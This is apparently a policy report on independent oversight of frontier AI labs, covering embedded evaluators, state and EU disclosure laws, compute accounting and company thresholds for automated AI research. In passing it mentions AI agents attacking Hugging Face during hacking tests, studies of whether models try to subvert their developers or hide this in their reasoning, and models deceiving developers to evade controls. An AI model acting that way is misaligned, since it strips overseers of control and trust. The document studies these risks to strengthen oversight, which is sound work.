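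The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books. They assess its loans, controls and management, and give it a confidential rating. Banks fund this supervision through compulsory fees but can't choose their examiners, so a company can pay for its own examination without making the examiner dependent on it.

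Inspectors can miss serious problems even when they are always on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were stationed at the plant.

AI companies are harder to inspect than nuclear plants and banks in three ways. An AI company can set the terms for evaluators it invites and end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Nuclear and bank inspectors also check against detailed rules, which AI largely lacks. A reactor's design hardly changes from month to month, while a frontier developer may start using a new model several times a year.

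The number of examiners matters too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process, while six researchers with full access would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the material. His point applies most to a general audit, since an even smaller METR team was enough to study the narrow question of whether Anthropic was speeding up.

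Government inspectors for AI could have a legal right of entry and could compare what they saw with intelligence about other countries. Their weakness would be a lack of expertise, and Brundage and colleagues advise against relying on governments alone for technical skill and speed. Chan and colleagues leave open whether officials or accredited private auditors should do the work. A government could also combine the two by choosing private auditors itself and giving them legal powers.

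### What Anthropic has allowed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

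Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to do the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fall short of that standard, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since their partnership of December 2025.

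METR's arrangement is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

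Control over publication was the hardest part to negotiate. A few days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under those terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

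These terms are stricter than those of METR's study of the acceleration, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. It is unclear how much more of that study would have been public under the new terms. Anthropic still gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and this is among the information outsiders most need to judge how fast research is moving.

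Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

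### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has the broadest task of the four. Its team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models attempted this in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding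 is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed to cover. METR may also do a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring if the two agree on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

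Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that there are no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

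The shortest earlier visit supports the critics' concern about time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in the end. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

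The agreements are still useful, because Apollo and METR may find dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring missed. But none of the four assignments is to measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how quickly its models are improving.

### Should the evidence be public?

Even an auditor with complete access needs a standard to audit against. Accountants check a company's books against accounting rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes here in her own name, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important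 questions. She recommends that outside investigators work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many different ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

Publication would help the companies themselves, because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing details privately and learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents. It would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Finally, publication would help readers judge whether an evaluator was thorough or lenient, which is hard to tell when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

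Anthropic argues for showing evidence to evaluators confidentially and letting them publish their reasoning and conclusions, because some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the evidence takes expertise to interpret, and that companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors and testing laboratories. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because financial auditors have agreed rules to follow, and Cotra starts from the point that AI has no such rules.

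Confidential checking works well when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a company ran an unreported training job. Public evidence matters more when competent people could interpret the same data differently, as in the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration. In that case, though, full publication might also help competitors speed up.

Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time will prevent complete openness. Her team's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Someone other than the company could choose a second team to read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. Brundage and colleagues include several independently selected teams at level 4, but a second opinion on a single disputed finding could come before the rest of that level is in place.

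### Employees who raise the alarm

Employees can notice problems that leave no trace in a company's records, such as reviewers approving AI-written changes without reading them or managers quietly redefining a figure before reporting it. They may also know about a new model months before any evaluator arrives. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for such reports. At level 4, they also want rewards for people who reveal computing power that the company hasn't accounted for.

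Staff who speak out risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three researchers say the November agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

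A warning from an employee is usually the beginning of an investigation. One person sees only part of a company and may misunderstand it or hold a grudge, so somebody with access has to check the claim. The absence of warnings proves little, because officials can't tell whether silent staff are contented or afraid. Employee warnings may also become less useful when they matter most, because fewer people will have first-hand knowledge of the research if AI agents take over most of it.

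### Watching chips and data centres

Outsiders can gather some evidence without a company's cooperation. Data centres are large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few of them hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power and that a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Outsiders can use construction records, satellite images and sales figures to estimate how much computing power a developer has and how fast it is growing.

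Such estimates could help show whether more chips explain an acceleration. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running research agents. A software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on chips already installed, so someone watching only buildings and power lines might see nothing unusual.

An auditor who wants to learn what the chips are doing needs compute accounting, a systematic record of how a company uses its computing power. The record has to be precise, because a company with 200,000 chips that can explain 95% of their use still has the equivalent of 10,000 chips unexplained, which may be enough to train a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take the company's word for it.

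Better algorithms gradually make this kind of observation less informative. *The Closing Window* gives estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might need about 33,000 in a year at the low estimate, or fewer than 2,000 at the high one. Observers who looked only for the largest sites would miss a growing number of capable models.

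### Developers who don't take part

All these arrangements cover companies that have agreed to them, and others disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. xAI has since signed the White House accord, but it is voluntary.

Outsiders can learn something about such developers from their products. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and test without permission, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3. But these tests come after release and reveal little about research inside the company. If a developer stopped publishing its best models, outsiders would lose even this evidence.

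Intelligence services could look for what companies and governments don't disclose, such as hidden data centres, smuggled chips and secret research programmes. *The Closing Window* points out that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them. This sign would be less useful if AI did most of the research. Intelligence agencies would find it much harder to estimate how far a foreign company had automated its work than to count its buildings. A government that found alarming evidence might be unable to publish it without revealing its methods.

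A verified agreement between countries could provide regular access that both sides expect, which spying can't. The hardest thing to prove would be that nothing has been left out. A government might open its commercial data centres but refuse to let foreign inspectors into military ones, even if it had nothing to hide there. Its rival would then have to accept some uncertainty or rely on intelligence instead. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification now, before they need it.

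The easiest thing to verify would be that the chips are switched off. Inspectors from a rival country could confirm that a data centre had no power without either side revealing its software. But the owners would lose all the benefits of using AI. An agreement that kept the chips running would probably need something like level 4, which Brundage and colleagues suggest might eventually be necessary for US-China cooperation on safety standards.

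## What does the law already require?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information about the dangers of their models. A company can't opt out of these requirements, though it can end most of its arrangements with outside evaluators when it chooses. To see how much early warning the laws would give, suppose a company trains a new model, uses it only for its own research and finds that the research is now going twice as fast. Would these laws require it to tell anyone?

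### Which companies the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws share their main definitions, which appear in the AGORA database's copy of the Californian text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

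Both limits could leave out a company in the middle of a takeoff. A start-up can have rich investors but no revenue, especially if it keeps its models to itself. As long as it released nothing, it would have to report only serious incidents. The compute limit becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. At the low estimate of that improvement in *The Closing Window*, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in a year, which is below the limit. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

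The laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Faster research is not on the list, so it matters under these laws only if it makes one of those incidents more likely.

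### What California requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so the reporting duty does not apply to a model that only the developer uses.

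The duty closest to our example requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

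An earlier version of the bill would have required more public disclosure. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed the internal risk assessments from public disclosure and narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A big developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

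SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who measured the doubling might not qualify, and the amendments removed contractors. Covered employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law. If an employee shows in court that speaking out contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

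### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but improves on it in several ways that matter for early warning. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred. They need the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also register with that office and name contacts for officials. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

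New York's office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could probably ask for figures on AI research automation without a new law. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable general power.

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires similar summaries and sets the same 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that registration and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. The penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

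Illinois stands out for requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's transparency rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets. It must also give the state a copy, which can be redacted too. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire an auditor, though the state passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026.

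The laws also differ in what officials can do with a warning. New York's office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other parts of government. California and Illinois expressly allow their officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but those clauses don't mention the summaries. A California emergency official who read in a summary that a company's internal models were becoming dangerous might therefore be unsure whether he could tell federal officials. Whittlestone and Clark feared that the people measuring AI systems would be disconnected in this way from those making decisions.

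### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

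Lawyers could argue about whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a model that never leaves the company, because those rules refer to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think that most internal models that do real work are covered. The Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent with access to a company's code and chips would probably be such a system. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

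Even on that reading, the company would have to be using the system in the EU. A developer whose researchers all work in California could argue that it is not doing so.

Companies that sign the Code agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, whether or not they have released the model. They must also give regulators a detailed report on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and update it when a change materially undermines their argument that the model is safe. But Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires this report only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, because if internal use puts a model on the market, its developer should owe the detailed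 report too.

### What the company with the doubled pace would have to say

The table applies each set of rules to the example. It includes a June 2026 executive order and the September 2026 White House accord, although neither of these federal arrangements is compulsory.

| Rules | Who would hear | What they would learn | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | A summary of any internal risk assessment | Within three months of the assessment, or on the company's own schedule | $1 million per violation |
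| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | The same | Within three months, or on an agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | State emergency agency, in confidence; an auditor from 2028 | The same; the auditor might see the records behind it | Within three months, or on an agreed schedule; up to a year for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
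| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission | That a large model exists, if the Act applies, and how the company manages risk in general | Two weeks for the model's existence; no date for the doubling | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive order | Nobody | Nothing, because the company isn't planning a release | – | None |
| White House accord | Perhaps an auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal deadline | None |

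None of these rules would require the company to report that its research pace had doubled. A state official would learn of it only if the company had assessed the resulting catastrophic risk and chose to mention the pace in its summary, and the company would not have to tell the public anything.

A company might not have to tell New York or Illinois about a model it uses only internally. The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and Latham & Watkins describes a similar limit in Illinois. These limits hardly matter once a model is on sale nationwide, but a company could keep an internal model in a single state. New York's law would still apply if staff in a New York office used the model.

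The three-month interval can also be misleading, because none of the state laws specifies when a company must make an assessment. A company could notice the doubling on 10 January, complete its next risk assessment at the end of April and send its summary on 30 June, almost six months after noticing the change. In the growth example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, the pace goes from twice to ten times the original in about seven and a half months, so officials would have less than two months left before it reached ten times.

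A summary can also leave out important information. Anthropic's public risk report, for example, did not mention that the company was unsure whether AI had already doubled its pace.

### Why the laws miss it

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to the rules for ordinary products. A manufacturer develops, tests and then sells a product, and regulators usually check it around the time of sale. An AI company may start relying on an internal model gradually, with no clear start date. It can also keep training the model and give it new tools.

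SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly cover internal use of AI models by requiring a company to describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" itself. Neither law defines "extensively," which could refer to how many people use the model, how long they have used it or how much they depend on it. A company might run thousands of research agents and still describe the work as an experiment rather than extensive use.

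Small changes can also add up before a company reports them. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February with more training, tools and tasks. By March it may be far more capable. If the company considers each change too small to report, the state learns nothing about them until the next summary.

Regulators can't easily correct for this, because they don't know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials can't demand information about an internal model until they show that the law covers it, but need that information to show it. Officials can use New York's register to find out which companies to ask, but it doesn't list the companies' internal models.

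IFP finds that federal and state law require almost no public disclosure about AI capabilities or how far companies have automated their research, and that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anything specific to automated research. A company could comply fully without disclosing the indicators that matter most for a takeoff, such as what share of its research is done by AI, how it divides its compute or how fast its models are improving.

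Even a serious incident can fall outside these laws. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The attack might qualify under the fourth type, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether it qualified, and officials could have challenged that decision only if they heard about the attack from someone else. In this case they could have, because Hugging Face disclosed it.

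### The view that the laws already reach internal models

Some lawyers and researchers read the law more broadly. In 2025, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release in most of the texts, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. That reading doesn't fit the three state laws, which were passed later and define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

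Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, separately cover large-scale risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and that both refer to loss of control. He considers this a vague but clear reference to the dangers of automated research. He is right that a company can't ignore these dangers just because it hasn't released the model. But a duty to consider whether faster research could lead to a catastrophe does not require the company to report how fast its research is going.

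A company's own framework may offer a better route. Under all three state laws, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises in its framework to notify someone when AI doubles the pace of research, it could be fined for breaking that promise. Anthropic has used a doubling as a threshold, so such a promise is plausible. However, the company writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 would let it remove the promise if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would at least learn that the company had dropped the threshold.

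The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. A company with such a threshold would take a legal risk if it announced that research was going at the usual pace when it knew the pace had doubled. It could avoid that risk by saying nothing. If it did make the statement, it could argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence.

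### What the federal government has done

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI companies give the government early access to new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that this access lasts up to 30 days before a wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order as the first to give the federal government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI before problems arise. Early access could help officials prepare for a model like Mythos Preview, but it wouldn't reveal a research model that a company never intended to release, or one that had already been speeding up the company's work for six months.

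The White House accord's pledge on outside auditors could cover such a model, though its value depends on what each company lets the auditors see.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would extend the states' approach to the federal level, through a department that already has AI experts, but the company in our example still wouldn't have to report its pace.

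The AI Incident Reporting Act, the June bill on internal models that can "materially accelerate" AI research, comes closer. But according to the wording IFP quotes, the model must have shown this ability "when unprompted". Research agents usually do what staff ask of them, so a company could argue that a model didn't count if it doubled the pace of research while following instructions.

A third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and models. Kwon and Casper see two weaknesses in the bill: officials would have to know which company to ask, and the ban on deploying a system without complying would not affect one that stays inside the company.

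The state laws may not last. An earlier executive order on state AI regulation set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Department of Justice. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and courts can strike one down. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a rule that covered only released models, officials would lose the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are the closest thing the United States has to a mandatory early warning.

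Companies might accept a federal rule more readily if it replaced several sets of paperwork. All three states already let a developer meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois will approve one only if it also requires independent audits. For now, the state laws overlap so much that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a national standard in practice.

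### Specific rules now, or later?

The main argument for acting now is that laws take a long time to pass and take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that the governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Illinois's audits also begin about 18 months after the governor signed that state's law. In the growth example, the pace of research increases tenfold in 17 months. A legislature that waited until an acceleration was obvious would probably finish too late.

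Federal rules would have other advantages. They could apply wherever in the country a company used its model, and Congress could set larger penalties. Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $200 million, which would be hard to treat as a routine expense.

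Deciding what should trigger a report is harder. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. This closely tracks the danger, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the compute used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover a harmless model that answers millions of simple questions and miss an efficient one that does brilliant research.

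Ball gives the best-known case for waiting. He doubts that policymakers could design good safety standards, and he thinks that trying would probably make safety and security worse. Advanced AI will also change what standards can achieve and what people want from them, so a rule written in 2026 might require a method that is useless by 2028.

Ball objects that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a way to check that companies follow their own frameworks. He compares this to making Walmart publish its accounts without ever having an auditor examine them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after SB 53 took effect, people were left to argue online about whether the company had followed its policy. Ball would prefer private auditors under public oversight. He estimates, with help from an AI agent, that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate,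 a developer with $20 billion in revenue could spend up to $20 million a year on audits, which is more than Brundage and colleagues expect even their most thorough audits to cost.

IFP's plan falls between the two because it would make reports on risk management compulsory but leave automation figures voluntary. It relies on company staff and industry bodies to revive the older custom of publishing technical information. But that custom faded when the information became valuable, and it would come under the most pressure during a race to automate research.

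Ball's doubts are convincing about rules for how to build a safe model, but less convincing as a reason not to ask how fast research is going. That speed is hard to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company told to report any doubling could often find a method that gave a lower figure. A law could avoid this by requiring a few figures at fixed dates, whether or not they looked alarming, and letting an expert agency choose and update the method. New York's office may be able to try this first, under its existing power to consider additional reporting requirements.

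## What should happen when a warning comes?

A law could give officials every figure on time without setting out how they should respond. For example, Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads reached 26% in August 2026, but neither the company nor any government had said what would happen at 25%, 50% or 90%. Nobody was obliged to respond, whether readers found the number alarming or routine.

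The response also takes time to prepare. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If a government waits for a warning before working out who may order a pause, and under what law, it will spend much of its lead time on that question.

### The companies' own thresholds

Safety frameworks come closest to supplying both a threshold and a plan for responding when it is crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, has a threshold for automated AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration", in which capabilities improve at twice the normal rate.

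The policy measures that doubling against two baselines, and progress must be twice as fast as both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

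Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a single year would have to bring that much to count as doubling. At 1.9 times the normal pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a year would bring about a 65-fold gain.

The table gives the thresholds for the same danger in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to change its rules, so OpenAI's wording in the table may become outdated.

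| Framework | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff, or progress doubles substantially because of AI | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, public reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
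| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same, though a board committee can overrule them | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | The company's governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
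| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same | Still stronger security and the same review |

OpenAI promises the firmest response, but its measure of pace would trigger that response very late. In the 17-month growth example, research reaches five times its original pace after 15 months and ten times after 17. OpenAI's measure requires a fivefold pace for several months, and by then research would be going more than ten times as fast as at the start. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier alarm. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of pace, would be reached more than seven months before the end of the same example, but it requires no halt. Google DeepMind's threshold, "substantially", doesn't specify an amount.

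In all three cases, the company decides whether it has reached its own threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

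### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment that, regardless of what its competitors did, it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

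Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. The argument is reasonable for a long pause but much weaker for a pause of a few weeks, which would probably do little to weaken a leading company's position. Competitors also sometimes match each other's safety commitments. Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, though letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

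The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has reached the threshold for automated research, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will get there soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither seems to apply now, because OpenAI is too close to the threshold for the first, and nobody has shown that all the competitors can make the case required for the second. Anthropic (2026) added in an April note that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which any company can do without a policy.

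### Did Anthropic cross the line?

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. The July revision excluded cases in which progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Progress could hold steady despite AI's help if discoveries got harder about as fast as AI got better at making them. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

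In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

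Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' November findings. "It looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed," she wrote in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling against either baseline. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next year. So Cotra's reading is fair, though METR's estimates are uncertain enough that others could easily disagree.

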